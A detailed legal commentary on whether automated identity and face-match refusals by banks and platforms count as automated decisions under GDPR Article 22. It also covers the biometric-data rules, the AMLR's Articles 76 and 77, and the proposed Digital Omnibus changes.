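Mandatory controls are easier to audit. An assessor can check whether the provider recorded a video, whether a laboratory tested its defences and whether an officer looked at the printed document. But ETSI's rules completely exclude some genuine evidence, such as documents with too few optically variable features.

Error limits come closest to what a firm cares about, though a test result depends on the faces, cameras and forgeries used. Limits also go out of date. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that NIST's draft rules on biometric login had cut the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, partly because the technology had improved.

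None of the standards caps the share of genuine people whom the whole check may refuse. The eIDAS annex sets no figure, ETSI lets each provider choose a target and allows it to miss that target, and the UK guide lets each firm decide according to its needs. NIST limits the error rates of individual tests, but those errors accumulate across the check. If a provider only just met NIST's limits of 10% for documents and 1% for faces, and the two kinds of error were independent, 89.1% of genuine applicants would pass both tests at the first attempt (0.90 × 0.99). Of the 98,000 genuine people in the earlier invented example, about 10,700 would fail, more than at the tighter threshold in that example. Retries and referees would let some of them pass, but NIST does not fix how many.

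The standards also leave the choice of level largely to others. OfDIA warns that a firm that demands more confidence than its risks justify may unfairly exclude people, but its guide does not explain how to assess those risks. A bank that wants a limit on wrongful refusals has to write one into its contract with the provider. To check whether the provider keeps to it, the bank must then sample refused applicants and establish by other means who they were.

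## When is the verdict an automated decision under data-protection law?

In the simplest set-up, a provider returns "declined" and the firm's sign-up system closes the application. If nobody reviewed the case, the GDPR may restrict the refusal, even when the firm has followed anti-money-laundering law and its provider meets every technical standard. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

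A firm may make a decision covered by Article 22(1) only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent (Article 22(2)). The firm must also offer safeguards such as human intervention, and stricter limits apply if the decision is based on biometric data. A decision outside Article 22(1) does not carry these extra duties, but the rest of the GDPR still applies to the personal data used to make it.

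### The three conditions

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22(1) applies only when three conditions are met. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, the part of its preamble that explains Article 22, states that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the term is broad, so a "declined" verdict that closes an application easily qualifies.

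"Solely" excludes decisions in which a person had a meaningful part. A refusal still falls under Article 22 if an employee confirms every refusal without examining it. The words "including profiling" are harder to apply to identity checks. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring clearly qualifies, and nobody in SCHUFA disputed it. Article 22 doesn't require profiling, because Article 22(1) covers automated processing "including profiling", which makes profiling one example of what it covers. A provider could still argue that a face comparison falls outside Article 22 because it only tests whether two pictures show the same person and so evaluates nothing. Recital 71 gives the provider some support by describing the decision as one "evaluating personal aspects", but a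 recital cannot narrow the article it explains. Many products also do more than compare faces. Software that marks an applicant down for a virtual mailbox or a recently moved phone number is assessing how far to trust them, which is profiling on any reading.

A legal effect changes a person's rights or legal position, as when a firm ends a contract. The GDPR does not explain what counts as a "similarly significant" effect. The sum at stake can apparently be small. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, describes a later case, C-203/22, in which a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. That case was mostly about what the credit agency had to disclose to her, so it is weak authority on how slight an effect can be. Refusing someone a bank account is much more clearly significant, since people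 need one to receive wages and pay rent.

### A prohibition or a right to object

The phrase "right not to be subject to" can be read in two ways. It may give people only a right to object, in which case a firm can let software decide until the person complains. It may instead be a prohibition, which would require the firm to have a legal ground before software decides anything, even if nobody complains. The difference matters a lot for identity checks because few refused applicants know that no human saw their case.

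The structure of Article 22 favours reading it as a prohibition rather than a right to object. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, a safeguard that would add very little if the person could stop the automated decision by objecting. The exception for explicit consent would also be unnecessary, since software could already decide about anyone who had not objected.

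The CJEU took this side in SCHUFA, holding that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which people do not have to invoke individually. The Court could perhaps have answered the question without this point, because OQ, the woman who brought the case, had asserted her rights. But it relied on the point again when it set out the consequences of its ruling, so the point is hard to dismiss as a passing remark. A data-protection authority can therefore act against a bank's automated refusals without waiting for a complaint.

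### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA sells businesses scores that estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

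OQ complained to Hesse's data-protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she challenged the decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU found all three conditions met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation that expresses creditworthiness as a probability. The second condition was met because scoring is profiling. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though SCHUFA had not itself refused her the loan.

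The Court then checked this result against the purpose of Article 22. It saw a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The score would then be merely preparatory, and SCHUFA could ignore the grounds and safeguards even though its calculation had in practice settled the matter. OQ also could not have obtained an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no "decision", and the lender could not have given one because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

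The Court of Justice left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether a provision of German law on scoring authorised the practice and contained adequate safeguards. If not, SCHUFA would have been acting without a legal basis.

### What "draws strongly" means

The CJEU gave no percentage for how heavily a decision must rely on a score. It used the phrases "draws strongly" and "a determining role", and its only measure of the score's influence was the finding that low scores almost always led to refusal. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, stresses how much the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of the facts.

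The measure concerns only bad scores. A lender may turn down many people with good scores because they earn too little or owe too much, but the score can still be decisive for everyone who scores below the cutoff. For an identity check, the equivalent measure is how often the firm refuses an applicant after a "fail", regardless of how often it accepts one after a "pass".

A bank can calculate that share but needs to interpret it carefully. At the looser threshold in the earlier invented example, the software refused 4,840 people, 2,940 of them genuine. If the bank's staff reviewed all these cases and overturned 1% of them, the bank would have followed the software in 99% of cases and still refused at least 2,892 genuine people. That comes close to "almost all cases" and suggests that the staff were not really examining the refusals. In the variant with 20,000 impostors, only about 11% of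 the refusals were mistakes, so reviewers who corrected every mistake would still have agreed with the software 89% of the time. The bank can therefore judge whether a high rate of agreement shows strong reliance only by comparing it with the share of refusals that are likely to be wrong.

The same score can therefore be an automated decision for one client and only an input for another. *The Schufa ruling*, a commentary on the MediaLaws website, makes this point about lenders, arguing that the score's effect depends mainly on how much weight they give it. A verification provider with 500 clients might be making automated decisions for 300 of them, and it could not know which ones unless its clients told it what they did with a "fail".

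### Does the reasoning fit an identity check?

If a bank refuses nearly every applicant who fails its verification provider's check, the case closely resembles SCHUFA. An outside company processes the applicant's data, and the bank acts on the result, often receiving only a verdict and a reason code. The bank has even less freedom than a lender, which may accept the risk of a poor score. Under Article 21 AMLR, a bank that offers no other way to verify identity practically has to refuse an applicant who fails.

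There are serious objections, however. The CJEU limited its answer to credit agencies and to probability values about a person's ability to pay in the future. Whether an applicant is the holder of a passport is a fact about the present, and the applicant may be able to prove it within minutes by trying again in better light, whereas nobody can fix a credit score by retrying.

The roles may also differ. SCHUFA and the lender were both controllers, the GDPR's term for those who determine why and how personal data are processed. A verification provider is commonly a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. In that case, the bank is the only controller, and the provider's software is part of how the bank reaches its decision.

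The weakest objection to treating the provider's verdict as a decision in its own right is that the ruling's wording is limited. The danger of circumvention exists whenever one company calculates and another acts. The possibility of trying again is a stronger objection, but only for applicants who can pass on another attempt. The strongest is that the provider is only a processor. This does little to help the bank, because an automatic refusal is then the bank's own automated decision, and Article 22 applies to the bank without the analogy.

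SCHUFA matters most to a bank where an employee issues the refusal after the software gives its verdict. Suppose the employee sees "fail: face mismatch", has no access to the images and refuses every time. The bank can argue that a human took the decision, but the judgment supports the view that the software took the decisive step and the employee only passed on the result.

### Hard cases

An automated request to retake a photo usually causes only a minute's delay, so it falls outside Article 22(1). This changes if no retake can succeed. Someone whose only document has a badly worn portrait may get the same request until they reach the provider's limit on attempts and the session ends. The software has then turned them away, but the logs may record only a series of requests and an expired session. A firm that counts only "declined" results as automated refusals will miss these people.

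When the software refers a case to a human, it leaves the outcome open, so a later refusal normally falls outside Article 22(1), provided the reviewer can examine the evidence and depart from the software's suggestion. However, the delay can itself be a significant effect. If software alone puts a claimant in a queue and a public body withholds their benefit for six weeks as a result, the claimant goes without money because of a choice no human made.

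A bank with branches can argue that a failed selfie check has less effect on applicants because they can still bring a passport to the counter. This alternative reduces the effect only if the applicant knows about it and can use it. The argument is weak if the refusal message reads "we cannot open an account for you", or if the nearest branch is 80 kilometres away and the applicant uses a wheelchair. An online-only bank can make the argument only if it offers another remote route. Where the person has the right to a basic payment account, the refusal may even have a legal effect, because it denies them something the law entitles them to.

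The gig worker's case is clearer. Some delivery and ride-hailing platforms periodically ask workers for a selfie to check that they have not lent their account to someone else. If the software finds no match and locks the account, the worker loses income at once, and the platform may have suspended its contract with them. A lockout of several days is significant, though one of a few minutes while the worker tries again probably is not. The platform cannot easily argue that the worker could have earned the money elsewhere, because they may have a rating, a schedule and a leased car tied to that platform. A more specific EU rule, Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on platform work, requires a human to take decisions that restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

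Age checks tend to meet the first two conditions more easily than the third. Software that estimates age from a face makes a statistical prediction about a person, so it resembles credit scoring more than a comparison with a passport does. But the consequence is often minor, for instance when an adult cannot open one website among many. Its significance depends on the service being restricted. Losing access to a social network matters more to someone who runs a business on it, or to a teenager who uses it to reach a support group, than losing access to a page selling wine. Recital 71 adds that automated decisions with significant effects should not concern children, which is a difficulty for age checks because their purpose is to find out who is a child.

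Opening an account creates a contract, which is a legal effect, so on a literal reading automated acceptance is also a decision under Article 22(1). Against this, Recital 71 gives only unfavourable outcomes as examples, and an applicant who gets what they asked for seems to need little protection. But the text supports the literal reading, under which a bank would need a ground under Article 22(2) for its whole automated sign-up process, not only for refusals. A cautious bank will plan for this. Accepted customers will rarely complain, but a person whose stolen passport was used by an impostor has reason to. The software processed the victim's data and approved an account in their name, though they never applied for one. If the account runs up debts, the effect on the victim is plainly significant.

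### Who answers for the decision

Article 22(3) places the duty to provide safeguards on the controller. This is usually the bank, because it decides that applicants must prove their identity and chooses a provider to verify it. The provider is then the bank's processor and must follow its instructions. A provider that starts determining the purposes and means of processing itself becomes a controller for that part, whatever the contract calls it.

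| What the provider does | Its likely role | Who answers for an automated refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the check on the firm's instructions and returns a result to that firm only | Processor | The firm |
| Also builds its own risk score from the data of many clients | Controller for the score | The firm, and the provider too if the firm draws strongly on the score |
| Designs a shared blocklist with several firms and agrees with them what a hit should lead to | Joint controller with those firms | All of them, and the refused person can turn to any one of them |

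Stripe derives a fraud signal from its other customers' experience, and this kind of feature can move a provider from the first row to the second. The warning is based on records that the bank usually cannot inspect, not on the applicant's conduct towards the bank.

Default thresholds are harder to classify. If the provider sets the score at which two faces count as a match, and the bank has never changed it or asked about it, the provider has in effect decided whom the bank refuses. The threshold could count as a technical detail that a processor may choose, or as a central feature of the decision. Either way, the bank remains responsible because it chose to use a product with that setting and to act on the results, but it is unclear whether the provider shares that responsibility.

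Anti-money-laundering law starts from a different idea of what a decision is. Article 18 AMLR, which lets a firm outsource the identity check, reserves six tasks for the firm itself:

- proposing and approving the assessment of the risks in its business as a whole;
- approving its internal policies, procedures and controls;
- deciding the customer's risk profile;
- deciding to enter into a business relationship or carry out an occasional transaction;
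- reporting suspicions and certain large transactions to the financial intelligence unit, unless it outsources this to another obliged entity of the same group in the same member state;
- approving the criteria for detecting suspicious or unusual transactions and activities.

The fourth item reserves the decision to accept a customer. A bank that sees only the applicants its provider has passed would find it hard to persuade a supervisor that it had kept this decision to itself. The bank might claim that it may let a provider refuse people, because the item, read literally, covers only decisions "to enter" into a relationship, but the provider would still have selected the group from which the bank accepts customers.

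The two laws together make it hard for a bank to deny that a refusal was its own decision. If it tells the data-protection authority that the provider decided, the anti-money-laundering supervisor may ask why it outsourced a decision that Article 18 reserves for the bank. The only position it can maintain with both authorities is that it always decides for itself, which confirms that the automatic refusals are its own decisions under Article 22. It then needs either a legal ground for its automated decisions or a person who actually makes them.

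### When the firm cannot see the logic

Making a firm responsible does little for a refused applicant if the firm does not know what happened. Suppose Amira applies to a bank online and fails the face check. The bank writes that it could not verify her identity. When she asks why, the bank finds only "declined" and a code for a face mismatch in its records. It does not know the score, the threshold or whether the image was too dark. She writes to the provider, which replies that it works for the bank and refers her back to it.

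The CJEU described this gap and responded by treating the agency's score as a decision, so that the person could ask the agency. That works if the provider is a controller. If it is a processor, Amira has no such claim against it and depends on what the bank can obtain from the provider. Article 28 GDPR helps the bank here, because it requires the contract to oblige the processor to help the controller respond to people who exercise their rights. A bank that accepts bare verdicts makes it harder for itself to comply with both this rule and the AMLR's duty to understand the provider's work.

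The contract can close most of the gap by entitling the bank to the component scores, the thresholds in force on the day, the images and the reason for each failed test. OneSpan's reports, which give the score alongside the threshold, show that providers can supply at least some of this. Part of the gap will remain because the numerical features that face-comparison software derives from an image have no plain meaning. The provider itself may be able to explain that the score was 0.79 and the threshold 0.80, but not why the score was not higher. An applicant given the two figures is still much better off than one told only "declined", because she can see that she narrowly missed and so has a reason to ask for a human to look at the two pictures.

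### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would turn Article 22(1) from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of the cases in which firms may take them. It would also let a decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if the firm could involve a human in making it.

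The second element would help banks more. At present, a refused applicant can argue that no contract requires software to decide, because clerks made these decisions for decades. Under the proposal, a bank could answer that it doesn't matter whether a clerk could decide. The preamble would require only that the bank choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave their response in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026). They fear that firms would read a list of permitted cases too broadly, and they want the text to reflect the prohibition that the CJEU found. They suggest wording under which a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "shall not be based solely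 on automated processing" unless one of the exceptions applies. They also want the preamble to confirm that people can still invoke Article 22 as a right.

The EDPB and EDPS agree with the Commission that a firm should not lose the contract exception merely because a human could have taken the decision. But they object to putting this clarification in the article itself, where it might suggest that any contract is enough. They would also count automated decisions as necessary only if the firm has no equally effective and less intrusive means, "automated or not". Under the Commission's text, a bank would compare its selfie check only with other software, but under the authorities' wording it would also have to consider a video call with an employee and show that the call would be less effective or no less intrusive.

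The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, moved away early from the Commission's structure for Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the change to that structure. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions except under specific conditions. It keeps the clarification that a firm may use software even if a human could make the decision. This would preserve the wording that the CJEU interpreted as a prohibition, while giving banks much of what they would gain from the Commission's second change.

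Another amendment in the June draft would extend the duty of data protection by design and by default to processors, such as verification providers, for the means and services they offer. The bank would remain responsible for why and how it checks applicants, but a provider whose standard settings stored every selfie longer than necessary could no longer argue that its clients should have changed them.

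The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. Its text on Article 22 may differ from the June draft. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mainly covers its rules for personal data, AI training, cookies and security incidents. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

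Negotiations between the EU institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has adopted its position, which Rudl reports should happen in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a pause in Parliament's talks because of divisions within the EPP, the largest political group. The privacy organisation noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and electronic privacy. EU heads of government had asked in March for agreement before the end of 2026. As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 is still in force, and banks and their providers must follow it as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA.

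## What legal ground allows the use of face data and automated refusals?

Software that refuses an applicant after a failed selfie check needs one permission under the GDPR to decide without a human and another to use the applicant's face. In other cases a firm may need only one. If software rejects an expired passport before the applicant takes a selfie, the decision is automated but involves no face data. If an employee compares the selfie with the ID photo and really decides for herself, the decision isn't automated, but any software that scored the match has still processed the applicant's face.

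An automated refusal needs one of the three grounds in Article 22(2): contract, law or explicit consent. Using face data to identify someone also needs an exception under Article 9, which otherwise bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as data on health or religion and biometric data that identify a person. Article 22(4) allows automated decisions based on special-category data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. A contract is not enough, so a firm that relies on one for its automated sign-up cannot rely on it for refusals based on a face match.

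### When a face becomes biometric data

Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them with technical means that allow unique identification or authentication, so a portrait in a file is not special-category data just because it shows a face. Face-matching software does this kind of processing when it turns an image into a template, the set of numerical features that it compares, but an employee who compares two photographs by eye does not.

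Article 9 of the GDPR covers biometric data used for "uniquely identifying" someone. A one-to-one match falls within this even though it only confirms a claimed identity, because the GDPR's definition of biometric data includes data that "allow or confirm" unique identification. Deleting the template after a few seconds does not change this, because creating and comparing it is already processing. Software that only judges whether a face is live, or how old it looks, may fall outside Article 9 if it creates nothing that could single the person out.

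### A bank and a marketplace

A bank that opens accounts online has anti-money-laundering duties, but an online marketplace that asks sellers for a passport and a selfie to deter fraud does not.

Contract is a weak legal ground for both the use of face data and automated refusals. A bank cannot open an account without identifying the customer, but Article 22(2)(a) requires the automated decision itself to be necessary for the contract, and an employee could decide instead. The Digital Omnibus may remove this obstacle, but unless Article 22(4) also changes, that would help only with refusals that are not based on biometric data.

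The bank is more likely than the marketplace to have a law that authorises its checks. From 10 July 2027 it can rely on Article 76 AMLR. Until then it depends on national law, and a general duty to identify customers does not by itself authorise face templates or automated refusals. The marketplace usually has no such law. Its legitimate interest in preventing fraud can justify the use of ordinary personal data under Article 6 GDPR, but legitimate interests are not among the grounds for automated decisions in Article 22(2) or for face templates in Article 9.

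| Ground | Bank opening an account | Marketplace with no anti-money-laundering duty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Doubtful for automated refusals; no help with face data | The same |
| Law | Article 76 AMLR from July 2027, on conditions | Usually none |
| Explicit consent | Possible if applicants can open the account another way | Possible if sellers can register another way; usually the only ground |

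### When consent is free

Under Article 7(4) GDPR, consent is suspect if a firm requires it for a service that does not need the data. Recital 42 adds that people must be able to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment. A seller who must either accept face matching or leave the marketplace cannot do so, so consent to face matching usually requires a non-biometric alternative.

A Spanish gym chain made facial recognition the only way in. After the consumer association Facua complained, the Spanish data-protection authority, the AEPD, imposed fines of €80,000, €50,000 and €30,000. According to the newspaper El Cronista, the total fell from €160,000 to €96,000 because the chain admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. The case was easy because a gym can offer a membership card instead.

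The alternative to the face match also has to stop impostors, because a criminal with a stolen passport will decline the face match if the other route is easier to fool. A bank could offer a national electronic identity, a branch visit, or a video call in which an employee compares the applicant's face with the passport portrait. These cost more than a selfie, and the bank may be tempted to hide them in a help page. Applicants can't choose between the two routes unless they know about both, so the bank needs to present the alternative before the camera opens.

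A bank that relies on consent needs it for both the biometric processing and the automated decision. Ticking a box to accept the terms of service covers neither. Some applicants can hardly consent freely, whatever options the screen offers, because the organisation checking them has far more power than they do. This applies to people claiming benefits from a public body and to couriers whose income depends on their account with a delivery platform.

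### Spain's fine on Yoti

In March 2026 the AEPD fined Yoti, a British company whose app stores a verified identity that people can show to many businesses. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, breaks the €950,000 down as follows:

- **€500,000 under Article 9.** Yoti had no valid legal ground for processing users' face data.
- **€200,000 under Article 7.** Yoti obtained consent to use data for research and development through a pre-ticked box.
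- **€250,000 under Article 5(1)(e).** Yoti kept data for longer than its purposes required.

Yoti's app stored a template of the user's face and matched a new scan against it when the user changed their PIN or recovered an account. Yoti argued that this authenticated users without uniquely identifying them, so Article 9 did not apply. The AEPD rejected the argument, called Yoti's position particularly negligent and treated the involvement of minors as an aggravating factor. Because the decision concerned a stored template, it is weaker authority on a check that compares a face once and then deletes the features. However, its reasoning that one-to-one matching falls under Article 9 also applies to such a check.

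Yoti appealed to the Audiencia Nacional, Spain's National Court, and by mid-April had obtained a suspension of the fine (Lauwereys and Brandstätter, *Digital wallet Yoti sees Spanish GDPR fine temporarily suspended*, 2026). Its chief executive said the company did not have to consider halting its services in Spain for the time being. On 3 September, however, Yoti announced that it would withdraw the app from Spanish app stores a week later. It now accepts that a retained template is special-category data and that consent must be free, but said that complying would mean removing "the biometric protections that sit at the heart of our app". MLex's *Yoti pulls Spanish ID app after €950,000 fine over processing biometric data* (2026) describes the objection more narrowly, saying that Yoti would have to offer a non-biometric option it considers less secure. Existing users can keep the app but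 get no updates, and Yoti hopes to republish it after the appeal.

*Biometrics, Digital Identity and GDPR* (2026), by AVPA, the trade body for age-verification companies, argues against the decision. It calls the AEPD's position a "Catch 22" because an app needs a biometric to link an identity to one person, using the biometric requires free consent, and consent is not free if the app requires the biometric. It argues that an optional PIN would break that link, because a parent can tell a child the number and a thief can watch someone type it. Passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a phone, have the same weakness now that Apple and Google let people share them.

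The point about PINs is sound, and it matters most for age checks, where people who share a PIN often want to help someone cheat. The claim that no alternative can replace the biometric is less convincing, because a trained employee can compare a face with a portrait and confirm that the identity belongs to the person without creating a template. This would be too slow and costly each time someone proves their age to a website, but it is feasible when a user recovers an account, one of the situations in which Yoti used the template. AVPA also concedes that the EU wallet framework accepts either a PIN or a biometric for unlocking the wallet and confirming transactions, which makes the AEPD's demand seem less unusual.

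The decision binds only Yoti, and the court may overturn it. AVPA has asked the European Data Protection Board for guidance, which would matter more than this decision for the rest of Europe.

### What Article 76 gives a bank

A bank can avoid the consent problem if the law permits the face match. Article 76(1) of the AMLR, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), lets obliged entities process special-category data as far as this is "strictly necessary" to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. The provision covers face templates because it refers to all the categories in Article 9(1) GDPR, though it does not single out biometric data.

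It is debatable whether a machine has to compare the faces. AMLA's February draft required controls to ensure that the person presenting a document is the person pictured, which favours some form of comparison. But under ETSI's standard, a video call can reach the higher level even if only an employee compares the faces, as long as software helps to check the document. A bank that wants to rely on strict necessity should therefore have evidence that its staff would miss more impostors than the software, or that it could not staff enough calls. A bank is safer if it offers the call as an alternative, because it can then show that it uses the software only for people who accept it. If a court finds the match unnecessary, the bank may still have valid consent, provided it asked for consent at the time.

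One-to-many searches are harder to defend. The AEPD also fined Aena, the Spanish airport operator, which kept passengers' templates in a central store and searched them at boarding. According to Biometric Update, the authority thought airports could speed up passenger flow in less intrusive ways, and that the harm from a breach appeared to outweigh the benefit. A provider that searches all its stored faces for repeat applicants keeps a similar database. Its purpose is more important, since an impostor who returns under a new name may be hard to catch otherwise, but the risk of a breach is the same.

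Article 76(2) sets four conditions for special-category data:

- The firm must inform customers and prospective customers that it may process such data to comply with the AMLR. This is a notice, and the applicant does not have to agree.
- The data must come from reliable sources and be accurate and up to date. The rule fits bought-in records better than selfies, but it could also matter when a passport portrait is nine years old.
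- The firm must not take decisions on the basis of the data that would lead to biased and discriminatory outcomes. A low average error rate is no answer if the software wrongly refuses one group much more often than another.
- The firm must keep the data highly secure, and above all confidential.

Article 76(3) applies the same conditions to data on criminal convictions and offences. Such data must also relate to money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing, and the firm must be able to tell allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions apart. If a provider labels a document "suspected" on a fraud blocklist that it shares with other clients, it is passing on an allegation. A bank that treats the label as proof of fraud fails to make the required distinction.

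Under Article 76(4), a firm may use data processed under the AMLR only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and must not process them for commercial purposes. A bank therefore cannot use its customers' selfies for marketing. Providers value such images as training data, but the bank most likely cannot let its provider use them to improve a product the provider sells to others. Yoti's pre-ticked box concerned a similar kind of reuse, but the fault there was how the company obtained consent, whereas Article 76(4) prohibits commercial use outright.

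### Which data may feed the decision

Article 76(5) permits automated decisions on three conditions. Under point (a), the system may process only data "obtained pursuant to Chapter III", the chapter on customer due diligence. The other two conditions require meaningful human intervention in decisions to accept or refuse a customer, and give the customer the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision.

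This could cause problems for fraud detection. The most obvious Chapter III data are the identity details and documents in Article 22, but many products also check the applicant's phone, how they type, and what other firms have recorded about them.

The narrowest reading would admit only the listed data and the documents. That is hard to square with Article 22(6), which itself lets a firm consult "reliable and independent sources". The widest would admit anything that helps the firm assess the customer, but then the condition would exclude almost nothing. The more plausible reading lies between them: the firm may use data that it gathered in order to carry out a specific due-diligence duty. Spending data that a bank bought for marketing would fail this test, while a query to a register of stolen passports would pass. Applied to common signals, it gives roughly these results:

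| Signal | Link to a due-diligence duty | Case for using it automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a list of stolen documents | Tests the document | Strong |
| Address is a known virtual mailbox | Tests the stated residence | Fairly strong |
| Phone number recently moved to a new device | Tests who controls the number, which Article 22 does not ask for | Uncertain |
| Many attempts from one device | Suggests an organised attack, but comes from security logs | Uncertain |
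| Typing or swiping rhythm | Says little about the claimed identity | Weak |
| Similarity to fraud cases at other firms | Draws on data that others gathered for their own purposes | Weak |

The GDPR's definition of biometric data, which the AEPD quotes in a legal report, includes behavioural characteristics as well as physical ones. If the software uses typing rhythm to recognise a person, the firm needs an Article 9 exception for it too.

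The condition on "data processed by such systems" probably concerns only the data about the applicant that enter the system when it decides. Read literally, it would also cover training data. Developers train face-matching models on images of people who were never the bank's customers, and no bank obtained those images under Chapter III, so almost every such model would be unlawful. The legislators can hardly have meant that, since the same sentence expressly permits AI systems.

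A bank could keep the doubtful signals out of the automated decision and show them to a human reviewer, who must still have grounds to use them. It could also use device data to block automated attacks on its website, a security measure that comes before any decision on a customer. If the bank leaves the doubtful signals out, the software may miss a fraud that the phone data would have exposed, and the bank must still show that its checks match its risks. Whichever reading it chooses, it should record which Chapter III duty each signal serves, because it may have to defend the choice to both an anti-money-laundering supervisor and a data-protection authority.

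### Biometrics under the user's control

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would add an exception to Article 9 for biometric verification. According to the Belgian legal site Lexgo, the exception would apply if the biometric data and the means of verification remain exclusively under the person's control. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed it. They also want the preamble to make clear that firms should use less intrusive methods where this is reasonable, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

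The clearest example of the exception is a phone that unlocks with its owner's face and never sends the face template anywhere. The usual selfie check would not qualify, because the applicant sends the image to the provider, whose servers do the matching. Matching on the phone would solve the legal problem, but an impostor who controls the phone may be able to tamper with the result. Yoti's app is a harder case. The company says that only the account holder can access and erase the account, which sounds like user control of the data, but the exception would also require the user to control the matching.

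The exception would not by itself permit an automated refusal. Article 22(4) refers only to explicit consent and substantial public interest, so a firm that automatically refuses people because a match on their own phone failed would still need one of those grounds, unless legislators also amend that paragraph.

### Keeping the record and deleting the face

Data-protection law requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need, but anti-money-laundering law requires them to keep the evidence of their checks. Article 77 AMLR sets the period at five years from the end of the business relationship, the one-off transaction or the refusal. If a customer opens an account in 2027 and closes it in 2047, the bank must keep the record until 2052. If the bank wrongly refuses a genuine applicant in 2027, it must keep that person's record until 2032.

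An applicant cannot shorten this retention period by asking for erasure, because Article 17 GDPR exempts data that the bank must keep by law. But the exemption covers only what the law requires, and the AMLR does not mention templates. If a supervisor wants to reassess a case, software can compute a new template from the stored images. The bank can therefore delete the template once the match is complete and keep the images, which are not special-category data unless someone processes them again for identification. For the deletion to have a practical effect, the bank should store the images where the matching software cannot routinely search them.

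The bank's duty to keep records does not entitle the provider to keep a copy. A provider acting as a processor must return or delete the data when the service ends, as the bank chooses, unless the law requires the provider to store them. A blocklist of refused faces works only if someone keeps the templates, so it needs a separate justification.

If the bank relied on consent for the face match and the applicant withdraws it, the bank loses its legal ground for keeping any face template it still holds, but it must keep the selfie if the selfie is part of its due-diligence record. The bank should explain this before it asks for consent. Otherwise, applicants will reasonably believe that withdrawing consent deletes everything.

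The marketplace has no legal duty to keep data for five years, so it must justify each retention period by its own purposes. Yoti's penalty shows what kind of periods the AEPD rejects. Rijo reports that the company kept templates for the life of an account, location data derived from internet addresses for five years, and images of documents flagged as fraudulent for up to two years. After a successful check, a marketplace could often keep only a record of the date, method and result. If it refuses a seller, it needs to keep the images a little longer, at least until the time for a complaint has passed.

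## May a customer be accepted or refused without a human?

Article 76(5) AMLR sets conditions for automated decisions, and only point (b) requires a human. In Springlex's text, point (b) covers any decision to enter into, refuse or end a business relationship, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or decrease the extent of customer due diligence. Each decision must be "subject to meaningful human intervention" in order "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision".

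This list includes acceptances, which is awkward for a bank that opens accounts within minutes and without staff. It also refers to due diligence, so if software finds that a typed address doesn't match a register and moves the customer to enhanced due diligence, that decision needs a human too.

Software may ask for a sharper photograph or a second document without a human, because those decisions are not on the list. Point (b) covers only one-off transactions, so it does not include holding back an existing customer's payment.

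### Before the decision or after a complaint

Under Article 22(3) GDPR, a firm that relies on a contract or on consent for an automated refusal must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, contrasts this review after the decision with human review before it. The later review happens only if the applicant asks for it.

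If a law authorises the automated decision, Article 22(2)(b) GDPR requires that law to contain its own safeguards. Article 76(5) AMLR provides them for obliged entities.

| | Article 22(3) GDPR | Article 76(5)(b) AMLR |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the intervention | The applicant's request | The decision itself; nobody has to ask |
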